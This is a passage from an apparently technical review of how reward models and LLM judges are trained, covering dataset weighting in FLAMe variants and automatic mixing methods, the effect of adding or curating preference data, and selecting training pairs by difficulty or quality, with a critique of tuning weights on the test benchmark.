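Maths data improved the code score and code data improved the maths score, but both lowered the safety score by 3 to 4 points, which is small enough to be chance on 740 pairs. Safety data improved every score, including maths by 6 points, perhaps because any practice at judging helps with the format. A dataset's category is therefore a poor guide to which skills it will improve, which is a reason to measure its effect before setting its weight.

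### FLAMe-RM

A developer can also change the weights late in training. Vu and colleagues made FLAMe-RM by training the finished FLAMe-24B for 50 more steps on four datasets in equal shares: HelpSteer, PRM800K's maths solutions, CommitPack's code changes and the harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF. At 8 examples per step, this added only about 400 examples, 100 from each dataset.

The RewardBench score rose from 86.0 to 87.8. The improvement came almost entirely from Chat Hard, where the score rose from 66.2 to 75.7 because the model ranked about 43 more of the 456 pairs correctly. Safety rose by 1.1 points, while Chat fell by 2.5 and Reasoning by 0.9.

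The Chat Hard gain is too large to attribute to the choice of test examples. It is hard to explain, because FLAMe-24B had already trained on all four datasets and 400 more examples can have taught it little. Ending training on comparisons between two responses may have changed how the model compares them. Vu and colleagues report no control run, such as 50 more steps on the original mixture, so the choice of these four datasets may have mattered less than it seems.

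The same 50 steps lowered the model's ContrSearch score by 12 points, so a very short run can evidently raise or lower individual scores by around ten points.

### FLAMe-Opt-RM

For FLAMe-Opt-RM, Vu and colleagues tried to find better weights for all 102 tasks at once. They call the method "tail-patch" fine-tuning, and it works as follows:

1. Take a copy of the model that has trained on the capped mixture for only part of the usual time, and that does reasonably but not very well on RewardBench.
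2. Train this copy on one task alone for up to 3,000 steps and measure its RewardBench scores. Do the same for every other task.
3. Rate each task's effect on Chat, Chat Hard, Safety, maths and coding. A large and stable improvement gets +2, a slight improvement +1, no clear change 0, and a large drop −1.
4. Group the tasks. A task is "generally helpful" if its five ratings add up to at least 5. It also joins the group for a category if it was among the most beneficial tasks there and took the score past a set threshold. All remaining tasks go into "others".
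5. Give each task a weight of 100,000 for being generally helpful, plus 30,000 for each category group it belongs to. Tasks in "others" get 3,000. The two most helpful tasks for each of Chat Hard, coding and safety, where the model was weakest, get a fixed 200,000 instead.
6. Go back to the original language model and train it on the new mixture for 5,000 steps.

Suppose a task gets +2 for Chat Hard, +2 for Safety, +1 for coding and 0 for the other two. The total is 5, so it is generally helpful. After training on it, the model scores 68% on Chat Hard, 87% on Safety and 80% on coding. The thresholds are 66%, 85% and 84%, so the task can join the groups for Chat Hard and Safety but not the one for coding. Its weight is

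$$100{,}000 + 2 \times 30{,}000 = 160{,}000$$

Training then draws from the task about 53 times as often as from a task in "others". If the task were one of the two best for Safety, its weight would be 200,000.

These weights depend on a task's measured effect, not its size, so a small dataset can outweigh a huge one. No task gets a weight of zero, even if it lowered every score. Vu and colleagues say they chose the numbers by intuition and did little to tune them. The ratings also come from only one short run per task, and the FLAMe-RM result suggests that such runs can produce large and uneven changes.

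After 5,000 steps, FLAMe-Opt-RM scored 87.0 on RewardBench:

| RewardBench section | FLAMe-24B | FLAMe-RM | FLAMe-Opt-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| Chat Hard | 66.2 | 75.7 | 77.0 |
| Safety | 88.5 | 89.6 | 86.2 |
| Reasoning | 94.7 | 93.8 | 92.5 |
| Overall | 86.0 | 87.8 | 87.0 |

All of the improvement over FLAMe-24B again comes from Chat Hard, while scores on the other three sections each fell by more than 2 points. The one-point overall lead could be chance, but matching FLAMe-24B after such a short run is still an achievement.

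### Did it need 25 times less data?

Vu and colleagues state that FLAMe-Opt-RM used about 25 times fewer training examples than FLAMe-24B. This is right for the final training run, where the ratio is 24, but it excludes the search for the dataset weights. They give batch sizes only for the finished models, so the table shows the search at both of those sizes.

| Training | Steps | Examples per step | Total examples |
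|---|---|---|---|
| FLAMe-24B | 30,000 | 32 | 960,000 |
| FLAMe-Opt-RM, final run | 5,000 | 8 | 40,000 |
| Search over 102 tasks | Up to 306,000 | 8 | Up to 2.4 million |
| Search over 102 tasks | Up to 306,000 | 32 | Up to 9.8 million |

At the full 3,000 steps per task, the search would have used 2.5 to 10 times as many examples as FLAMe-24B's entire training. It also required producing the partly trained copy and evaluating each of the 102 versions on RewardBench at least once.

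Vu and colleagues point out that a developer needs to run the search only once for each application. Each later run on the new mixture uses 920,000 fewer examples than FLAMe-24B, so the savings would offset the examples used in the search after three runs at the smaller batch size or eleven at the larger. They also suggest searching with a smaller model, which would take less compute but would work only if tasks that help a small model also help a large one.

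A developer can also tune a single feature of the mixture by hand. For FARE, Xu and colleagues trained several versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge, varying the share of targets that give only a verdict, without a critique, between 30% and 70%. This takes only a few runs, but it sets one proportion instead of 102 weights.

For anyone who already has FLAMe-24B, FLAMe-RM is the better bargain. It scored slightly higher on RewardBench with 400 extra examples and no search.

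### Choosing weights on the test itself

The larger problem is that Vu and colleagues chose the weights using RewardBench scores and then reported the RewardBench score as their result. Developers normally tune on a separate development set and keep the test for the end. RewardBench has no development set, and Vu and colleagues could not build a substitute because RewardBench scores were only weakly related to scores on their other tests.

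RewardBench could have been split in two, with the weights set on one half and results reported on the other. The thresholds show how closely the method fits the test. The maths threshold is 99.8% of 447 pairs, so a task passes only if the model gets at most one pair wrong. Since formatting gives away many of the right answers in that section, a task could pass by teaching the model to notice the formatting.

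Vu and colleagues reply that FLAMe-Opt-RM also did well on their other tests, which they take as evidence that it had not overfitted to RewardBench. Their figures only partly support this.

| Benchmark | FLAMe-24B | FLAMe-Opt-RM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankGen | 62.1 | 69.5 | +7.4 |
| SummFeedback | 48.0 | 52.3 | +4.3 |
| LitTrans | 67.2 | 69.5 | +2.3 |
| Dipper | 48.3 | 48.3 | 0.0 |
| CoPoet | 53.6 | 52.9 | −0.7 |
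| LLM-AggreFact | 81.1 | 80.2 | −0.9 |
| HHH | 91.4 | 89.1 | −2.3 |
| LFQAEval | 74.2 | 69.5 | −4.7 |
| AlpacaFarm | 58.2 | 53.1 | −5.1 |
| HelpSteer | 48.4 | 35.9 | −12.5 |
| ContrSearch | 69.9 | 48.7 | −21.2 |

The changes in the first nine rows average out to zero, as one would expect from Vu and colleagues' reply. The losses in the last two rows are too large to be chance. On ContrSearch, FLAMe-Opt-RM does no better than guessing and loses nearly all of the benefit of FLAMe training. On HelpSteer, it scores below GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, even though HelpSteer is in the training collection.

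The HelpSteer loss makes sense given how the search worked. RewardBench contains only comparisons between two responses, so a task that teaches a model to rate one response from 0 to 4 was unlikely to be rated highly in the search. If six tasks hold the fixed weights of 200,000, a task in "others" supplies at most about 80 of the 40,000 training examples, which is little practice at using a rating scale.

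The shorter training could also explain the losses, since FLAMe-24B saw 24 times as many examples. Training both mixtures for the same length of time and comparing them on all 12 benchmarks would separate the two explanations. Vu and colleagues compare them this way only for the first 5,000 steps, and only on Chat Hard and Safety, where the new mixture improves much faster.

None of this settles whether FLAMe-Opt-RM overfitted to RewardBench. Specialising can make a model worse at rating responses even if it hasn't overfitted. Testing the skills RewardBench measures on new prompts and responses would be a better check.

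### Methods that set the weights automatically

Many automatic methods for weighting datasets were developed for pretraining, in which a language model first learns from huge amounts of text. *FastMix* (2026) describes one of them, RegMix, which trains hundreds of small models on different mixtures and fits a formula that predicts the best one. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) notes that methods which train an extra model to find the mixture use far more compute than simple rules. That may be worthwhile before a large pretraining run, but fine-tuning a reward model takes so much less compute that the search could easily use more than the training itself.

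*AutoMixAlign* keeps the cost down by adjusting the weights during training. Corrado and colleagues first train a specialist model on each dataset. They then train one general model on all the datasets and give more weight to those where it lags furthest behind the specialist. The lag on dataset $i$ is

$$\text{lag}_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{z} \max\left(L(z) - L_i(z),\, 0\right)$$

where $L(z)$ is the general model's loss on example $z$ and $L_i(z)$ is the specialist's. Suppose a dataset about poems has a loss of 0.60 and its specialist gets 0.55 on every example, while a coding dataset has a loss of 0.40 and its specialist gets 0.20. The coding data gets more weight, although its loss is lower, because there is more left to learn from it. This suits human preferences well. People disagree about poems, so the loss on that data will stay high however long the model trains.

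Together, the specialists take as many training steps as the general model, so the method needs about as much training as two ordinary runs, regardless of the number of datasets. Corrado and colleagues report improvements of up to 9.42 points over equal shares. The gains over whichever simple rule did better were 6.3, 0.6 and 3.4 points on their three combinations of datasets. These gains are still useful, but they come from DPO with only two or three datasets at a time.

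Corrado and colleagues also compared applying a weight by multiplying a dataset's loss by it with applying it by drawing from the dataset more often. They combined 10,000 safety pairs with ten copies of a 250-pair coding dataset, treated as ten separate tasks. The model trained with loss multiplication drew equally from all 11 tasks, so it trained on only about 1,136 safety pairs, and at most 90% of its responses were non-toxic. The model trained with changed sampling rates reached almost 100%. For a collection with many small tasks, changing the sampling rate looks like the better choice.

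*DreamPRM* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns dataset weights while training a reward model that scores each step of solutions to problems that include images. The model trains on 15 datasets, each with a starting weight of 1. After every five training steps, the method measures the model's loss on a separate dataset, MMMU, and adjusts the weights to lower it. The whole process took about 10 hours on two A100 GPUs for a 2-billion-parameter model.

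The final weights ranged from 0.55, for a set of easy questions about diagrams, to 1.49, for a set that needs several steps of reasoning. On five benchmarks, choosing among eight solutions with this reward model gave scores 1.5 to 3.2 points higher than choosing with one trained on unweighted data. This is a fairer test than FLAMe-Opt-RM's, because Cao and colleagues set the weights on one dataset and measured the results on others. But human labels may have different faults from the training labels used here, which came from an automatic procedure that completes a solution several times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer.

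Su and colleagues found that equal sampling does not correct for differences in critique length between domains. Their generative judge learns from every word of its critiques, and its critiques of maths solutions are long. Maths made up 63% of the generated tokens (words or parts of words), code 22% and safety 15%. They corrected this by multiplying each domain's training signal by its target share divided by its actual share. If the target were a third for each, the multipliers would be 0.53 for maths, 1.52 for code and 2.26 for safety.

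The correction raised the average score across 12 tests from 77.6 to 79.5. Code scores rose by 3.4 points and safety scores by 2.5, while maths scores barely changed. The correction adds almost no computation because the program only has to count tokens, but someone still has to choose the target shares. A collection like FLAMe could have the same problem if its loss is averaged over tokens, because some of its targets are a single letter and others are written explanations.

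| Method | What gets a weight | Cost of finding the weights | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAMe-Opt-RM | 102 tasks | Up to 306,000 training steps | Matched FLAMe-24B on the benchmark that set the weights |
| *AutoMixAlign* | 2 or 3 datasets | About one extra training run | 0.6 to 6.3 points over the better simple rule, with DPO |
| *DreamPRM* | 15 datasets | Part of a 10-hour run on two GPUs | 1.5 to 3.2 points on separate tests, with automatic labels |
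| *RM-OPD* | 3 domains | Almost none, but people set the targets | 1.9 points on average over 12 tests |

Both *AutoMixAlign* and *DreamPRM* appear to need less compute than FLAMe's search, and both have better evidence. Neither has been tried on close to a hundred tasks with human labels, so capped proportional sampling remains a reasonable starting point for such a collection. Correcting for target length is easy enough to try alongside it.

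*A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) uses data closer to FLAMe's. It learns dataset weights from HelpSteer, using several validation sets at once. However, its reward model is a simple network only five units wide, so the experiment mainly shows that the algorithm runs.

A single weight per dataset treats the dataset's best and worst examples alike. According to *DreamPRM-1.5* (2025), dataset weights fell short of the best achievable result even when they were set using the test data. Its method instead gives each example its own weight. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) weights individual preference pairs to remove a reward model's biases. It estimates how giving more weight to each pair would change the model's loss on each part of RM-Bench, calculates the weights that should produce the desired change, and retrains the model. Because RM-Bench is used to set the weights, it can no longer serve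 as an independent test of the result.

Another approach is to prepare for test data that differs from the training data. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trains a reward model to do well on the mixture on which it performs worst, within a set distance of the training mixture. This in effect puts more weight on the examples with the highest loss. With 400,000 training pairs, RewardBench scores improved as the distance grew to 0.2, then fell. Such a method cannot distinguish hard examples from wrongly labelled pairs, which also have a high loss.

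## Does adding more data make a better reward model?

A curator must decide how to weight the datasets already in a mixture and whether another is worth adding. Liu and colleagues tried the simplest policy, adding everything. They trained a reward model on each of 39 open datasets and another on the whole pool, then compared the models' average scores on seven benchmarks.

Training on the combined data gave an average score of 68.9. The best single entry, a mixture that the Allen Institute for AI built for one of its OLMo 2 models, averaged 69.4. Liu and colleagues conclude that simply accumulating preference pairs does not improve a reward model. Their results support that, but the 0.5-point gap doesn't show that pooling does harm. Models trained on similar subsets of data differed by up to 0.6 points in a separate check, and the best of 39 scores is probably partly due to luck.

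Pooling is a fairly safe choice for someone who can't test all 39 datasets. Only two datasets beat the pool, and the median dataset averaged 65.7. But pooling uses more data than necessary, since HelpSteer3 reached 68.2 with about 40,000 comparisons.

### What each dataset teaches

The averages hide large differences between benchmarks.

| Training data | PPE, human votes | PPE, correct answers | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | Average of seven |
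|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 39 datasets | 65.5 | 63.3 | 65.8 | 70.2 | 68.9 |
| OLMo 2 mixture | 63.1 | 61.4 | 66.7 | 71.4 | 69.4 |
| UltraInteract (reasoning problems) | 60.0 | 64.4 | 47.4 | 69.8 | 63.5 |
| Chatbot Arena, 100,000 votes | 69.4 | 60.3 | 52.2 | 58.4 | 61.7 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness only | 41.9 | 49.2 | 31.3 | 56.3 | 44.8 |

Each of the seven benchmarks has a different dataset in first place, and the pool comes first on none of them.

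Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. A reward model trained on these votes gets the highest score, 69.4, on PPE's human preferences, which come from the same site. The same model does poorly on RewardBench 2 and on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer can be the one with the more polished style. Its PPE score therefore partly reflects familiarity with the preferences of one site's voters.

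A reward model trained on the harmlessness data predicts human votes less accurately than guessing, which fits what Bai and colleagues found when they trained mainly on harmlessness. The safest reply to many requests is an unhelpful one, so a model needs other data to learn when caution is unnecessary.

Adding data can help a lot when it fills a gap. Judging by their names, two mixtures from the RLHFlow project differ mainly in whether they include safety data. The average score was 66.2 without it and 68.9 with it. Most of the gain came on RM-Bench and RewardBench, which both have safety sections.

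### Curated and uncurated pairs

Liu and colleagues tested how scores change as a collection grows, using an early version of SynPref-40M with 16 million pairs. When they added 12 million pairs without curation, the reward model did no better than one trained on the small starting dataset. When human labels guided the curation, scores kept rising, and the largest gains came from those same later additions.

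Random label errors probably don't explain the flat result, since they tend to cancel out. A bias shared by the models or automatic methods that labelled the pairs is more likely, because Liu and colleagues had used all the pairs with original human labels in the earlier stage. The result is therefore a reason for caution about uncurated synthetic labels, but much weaker evidence about uncurated human judgments like those in FLAMe.

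An 8-billion-parameter model overtook the previous best open reward model after training on only about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million. The previous best has 70 billion parameters and averages about 73.5 on six benchmarks. The finished 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 26 million pairs, averages about 86 on the same benchmarks. The later pairs clearly helped, but gaining another 12 points took about 90 times as much data.

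The starting language model also matters. On the same 26 million pairs, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85.8 over all seven benchmarks, and one built on Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3. That gap is far larger than the difference between any two of the best dozen open datasets.

### WorldPM's forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of human judgments in *WorldPM*, a project at Alibaba and Fudan University. They took pairs of answers to the same question on public forums and treated the answer with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as preferred.

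They first trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each forum. The model trained on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, scored 84.4 on RewardBench, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. The choice of forum changed the score by up to 15 points, even though the number of pairs stayed the same. A model trained only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics site scored 83.3, so a model trained on a narrow subject can still learn to judge others.

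Wang and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs and tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on test sets built by others.

| Kind of test | Example | Effect of more forum data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spotting a well-written answer that contains a false fact | Loss fell for all three models |
| Objective | Choosing the correct solution to a maths or coding problem | Loss fell steadily for the 72B model, on a few tests for the 7B model and on none for the 1.5B model |
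| Subjective | Predicting which chatbot answer a person preferred | No downward trend for any model |

On some of the harder objective tests, the 7B model's loss rose as it trained. More data therefore does not substitute for a more capable base model. A small model may be unable to identify which of two proofs is right, however many votes it is trained on.

Results by answer length suggest why so much data was useful. People preferred the longer answer in most pairs, and the model soon ranked 82% of these correctly. On pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, it started at only 57% and improved slowly throughout training. A few examples are enough to teach a model to favor longer answers, but it needs many more to learn when the shorter one is better.

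### Why subjective scores stayed flat

Wang and colleagues suggest that this progress lowered the model's scores on subjective tests. As the model relied less on length and formatting, it disagreed more often with test labels, from people or GPT-4, that favored long and heavily formatted answers. To check, they estimated how much style affected each set of labels and corrected for it. After the correction, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on most of the subjective tests.

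Even with the correction, scores did not improve with more training data, which Wang and colleagues call an open question. The correction also made little difference on HelpSteer2, whose trained annotators followed detailed guidelines, and the loss there showed no downward trend either.

Overconfidence is another possible cause, because the loss can rise even when the model's choices stay the same. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B. If the model gives A a probability of 0.70, its average loss is 0.61. If further training widens the score gap to 3, the model still picks A, but its average loss is

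$$0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 3.05 \approx 0.95$$

However, the style correction also rescaled the scores to minimize the loss. This should remove most overconfidence, but the improvement still did not appear.

Part of the answer may be that "subjective" covers several standards. Wang and colleagues had their models choose the best of 256 responses to each prompt from two chat benchmarks, and another language model judged the chosen responses. On Alpaca Eval, which asks for the response people would prefer, the 72B model did best after 600,000 training pairs. On Arena Hard, whose instructions ask for helpful, relevant and concise answers, it kept improving until about 10 million. Training on forum data made the model favor concise answers, which only Arena Hard rewarded.

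### Forum votes as preparation for other data

Wang and colleagues also trained the forum-trained models further on other preference datasets. The figures below compare 72B reward models without and with forum training on three parts of PPE.

| Test | HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | RLHFlow mixture, 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 70.5 → 78.8 | 75.0 → 79.5 | 82.3 → 82.4 |
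| Maths | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Human votes | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |

The forum stage helped most when little other data was available. With 800,000 pairs, the gain in coding almost disappeared.

*Nemotron-Cascade* reports a similar pattern from a separate team. NVIDIA trained the WorldPM model and an ordinary Qwen2.5-72B on the same 82,000 pairs. The WorldPM version was ahead early in training, but the ordinary model caught up and finished with a RewardBench score of 95.2 to WorldPM's 94.1. The final difference is small enough to be due to chance, so the 15 million forum pairs mainly helped the model early in training.

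### FARE and general-purpose models

For generative judges, the alternative to training on a large collection is to use a strong language model with no special training as a judge. Xu and colleagues trained FARE-20B from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B on their 2.5 million examples and compared both models with GPT-5.

| Test | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (reasoning) | 59.4 | 64.3 | 84.9 |
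| ReasoningJudgeBench (more varied reasoning) | 50.5 | 57.1 | 79.6 |
| PPE, correct answers | 71.7 | 74.4 | 87.0 |
| RM-Bench (resisting style) | 89.9 | 90.5 | 93.8 |
| VerifyBench-Hard (matching an answer key) | 83.6 | 85.1 | 90.5 |
| ProcessBench (finding a wrong step) | 73.9 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| When2Call (choosing whether to use a tool) | 61.3 | 76.7 | 75.8 |

FARE-20B improved on its starting model in every test, though some gains are small. The JudgeBench scores imply a test of 350 pairs, so the 4.9-point gain amounts to 17 pairs and could be chance on its own. The two large gains are in finding faulty steps and judging tool use, specialised tasks that the training data covered directly. For When2Call, that data included preference pairs from the same project.

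GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than FARE-20B on general reasoning. It could also reason for longer, since Xu and colleagues ran it at medium reasoning effort and trained FARE from gpt-oss at low effort. A judge has to work out whether an argument is right, and models seem to learn this less well from millions of verdicts than from general training on a larger scale. General models have also improved since GPT-5.

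The size of the smaller FARE-8B's gain depends heavily on which model it is compared with. It scored 55.7 on JudgeBench, up from 48.3 for the model it started from, a lightly trained version of Qwen3-8B. Xu and colleagues used that version because the finished one is hard to fine-tune further. But the finished Qwen3-8B scored 52.3 with no training as a judge, and it slightly beat FARE-8B on RM-Bench and the correctness portion of PPE.

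Specialised training still has several uses. The most obvious is reducing cost, because reinforcement learning can require millions of verdicts. FARE-20B uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token, and a developer can run it on local hardware. When Xu and colleagues used it to check answers during reinforcement learning, the resulting language model averaged 45.2 on six tests. This was 14.1% higher than with a program that compared the text of the answers, which implies an average of about 39.6 for the simpler method.

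A trained judge can also adapt to a narrow task with little extra data. In judging the quality of software tests, FARE-20B beat gpt-oss-20B by 11.7 points, and training on another 15,000 coding pairs added 10.5 more. More data also seems to have improved consistency. Judges often change their verdict when the two responses swap places, and Xu and colleagues found that FARE-8B became robust to this only after training on a large amount of data.

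### Small mixtures

*Nemotron-Cascade* got its RewardBench score of 95.2 with 82,000 pairs, about one three-hundredth as many as SynPref-40M's curated set. About 46,000 of them came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, excluding HelpSteer3's ties. To generate most of the rest, NVIDIA had a language model rewrite each prompt to be slightly off-topic and a stronger model answer the rewritten version. That answer becomes the rejected response to the original prompt, and a weaker model's direct answer becomes the preferred one, so the reward model can't get the pair right by favouring the stronger model's writing style.

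The 72-billion-parameter base model also contributed a lot to the high score. A 7-billion-parameter version trained on the same data scored 92.0. RewardBench also no longer separates strong reward models well, so a score of 95 doesn't show that training on 82,000 pairs is as good in every way as training on 26 million.

The small mixture limited the prompts NVIDIA could use for reinforcement learning. When prompts were unlike those in the reward model's training data, training often became unstable or even collapsed. The team therefore reused prompts from the preference data and left out mathematics and competitive programming, which it handled with automatic checks. A developer who needs rewards for a wider range of prompts has a good reason to collect a wider range of judgments.

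Changing the training method can also get more from the same data. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter generative judge on 60,000 pairs covering chat, code, maths, safety, instruction following and writing. Its average over seven benchmarks rose from 62.9 to 65.9 when they rewarded only correct verdicts, and to 69.2 with EnGRICH, which also rewards critiques that make the right points. EnGRICH thus added 3.3 points without new data, slightly more than the 3.0 points gained by training on the pairs with verdict rewards alone. Two of the seven benchmarks come from datasets that also supplied training pairs, but scores rose on the other five too.

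Li and colleagues then kept all 60,000 pairs and varied how many came with a human critique, from none to 12,000. More critiques gave better results, and even the smaller numbers helped. Someone with a fixed budget might therefore gain more by paying people to explain some existing judgments than by collecting new ones.

*CDRRM* (2026) reports an even earlier plateau. Its judge, which receives a written rubric for each pair, improves as its training data grows from 1,000 to 3,000 examples and then stays level up to 20,000. *CDRRM* attributes this to the rubric already stating what matters, so the judge only has to learn to apply it. The judge still needs good rubrics, but the model that writes them also needed little data. The system averaged 85.6 when that model had trained on 1,000 examples and 86.0 with 12,000.

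### Choosing pairs by difficulty or quality

If much of a dataset is redundant, a curator could keep only the most useful pairs. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, looked for the hardest ones. Their method uses two versions of a language model, one from before preference training and one from after it, and calculates

$$\text{gap} = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(\text{preferred})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{preferred})} - \ln\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right]$$

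where $\pi$ is the probability of a response after preference training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability before, and β is a constant. If preference training made the preferred response four times as likely and the rejected one twice as likely, the gap is β ln 2. A small gap means that the model barely tells the two apart, so the pair should have more to teach.

Qi and colleagues kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps and trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on them. The RewardBench scores were:

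| Dataset | Pairs | All pairs | Hardest 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 70.1 | 70.6 | 68.8 |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 78.1 | 75.9 | 71.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 73.9 | 73.3 | 70.2 |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 75.6 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

Training on the hardest tenth of the data always beat training on a random tenth, and it roughly matched training on the full data for three of the four datasets. On Skywork, the overall score was 2.2 points lower than with the full data, but scores for individual skills changed much more. The score for hard chat comparisons rose from 68.9 to 77.9, while reasoning fell from 83.5 to 61.4. Selecting by difficulty can evidently remove most of the data a model needs for one skill, so a curator of a multitask collection should select by difficulty within each task.

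Randomly discarding 90% of SHP, the largest dataset, lowered the score by only 1.3 points, so most of its pairs are redundant. But neither random sampling nor the method of Qi and colleagues reduces labelling, because both start with fully labelled datasets. Their method shortens training, but two models must first process both responses in every pair.

*When Data is the Algorithm* selects for quality instead. It used language models to rate the prompts in five open datasets and a reward model to check which response in each pair was better. In four of the datasets, the reward model agreed with the label on only 70% to 80% of pairs. The paper kept pairs with good prompts, useful task types and labels that agreed with the reward model. The resulting mixture, UltraMix, is 30% smaller than the best of the original datasets but gave better results on key benchmarks. Filtering only on prompt quality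 or only on the reward model's ranking was not enough. These results come from training language models directly on the pairs with DPO, so they may not carry over fully to reward models.

The two methods treat some pairs in opposite ways. When a model scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one, the gap is negative, so Qi and colleagues put the pair at the top of their list. UltraMix's filter counts the same disagreement against the pair, and Liu and colleagues got good results by reversing the labels of many such pairs. Each approach can be right, because some of these pairs are mislabeled and others are difficult cases that the model gets wrong. Telling them apart requires better evidence than one model's scores, such as a sample checked by people.

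For code, tests can provide evidence that a preference label is correct. *CodeScaler* (2026) builds its pairs from 24,000 programming problems with verified tests, matching solutions that pass every test with solutions that fail at least one. It avoids problems with weak tests because wrong programs could pass them and be falsely labeled as correct.

### Fitting the results together

Whether more data improves a reward model seems to depend less on whether anyone has filtered it than on how it was labeled. Millions of unchecked forum votes improved the models in WorldPM, but 12 million uncurated pairs in SynPref-40M did not help. The forum votes came from StackExchange, where there are many voters, who often know the subject and can mark down a wrong answer. The SynPref-40M pairs had no original human labels.

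More data can evidently improve predictions of people's tastes if its labels reflect the same tastes as the test, despite the lack of a trend on subjective tests. Skywork's older reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.2 on PPE's human votes, and the one trained on 26 million curated pairs scored 77.3. Some of that rise may come from other Chatbot Arena votes in the training data, but training on 100,000 of those votes alone gave only 69.4. On a private set of comparisons, Liu and colleagues' model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, and GPT-4o did 74.3% of the time.

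The results from small mixtures mostly show how well a reward model can perform on familiar kinds of prompts with good labels and a capable base model. They are weaker evidence about unusual prompts, rare exceptions and consistency, where the large collections had clearer benefits.

A curator can test a collection by comparing a reward model trained on a random tenth of it with one trained on all of it. If the scores are close, more pairs from the same sources will probably add little, and the money is better spent on missing tasks or more careful labels. Liu and colleagues suggest stopping when another million curated pairs adds less than about 0.3 points to the average benchmark score. That threshold is half the difference they saw between similar subsets, so a curator would need to average several training runs to measure it.
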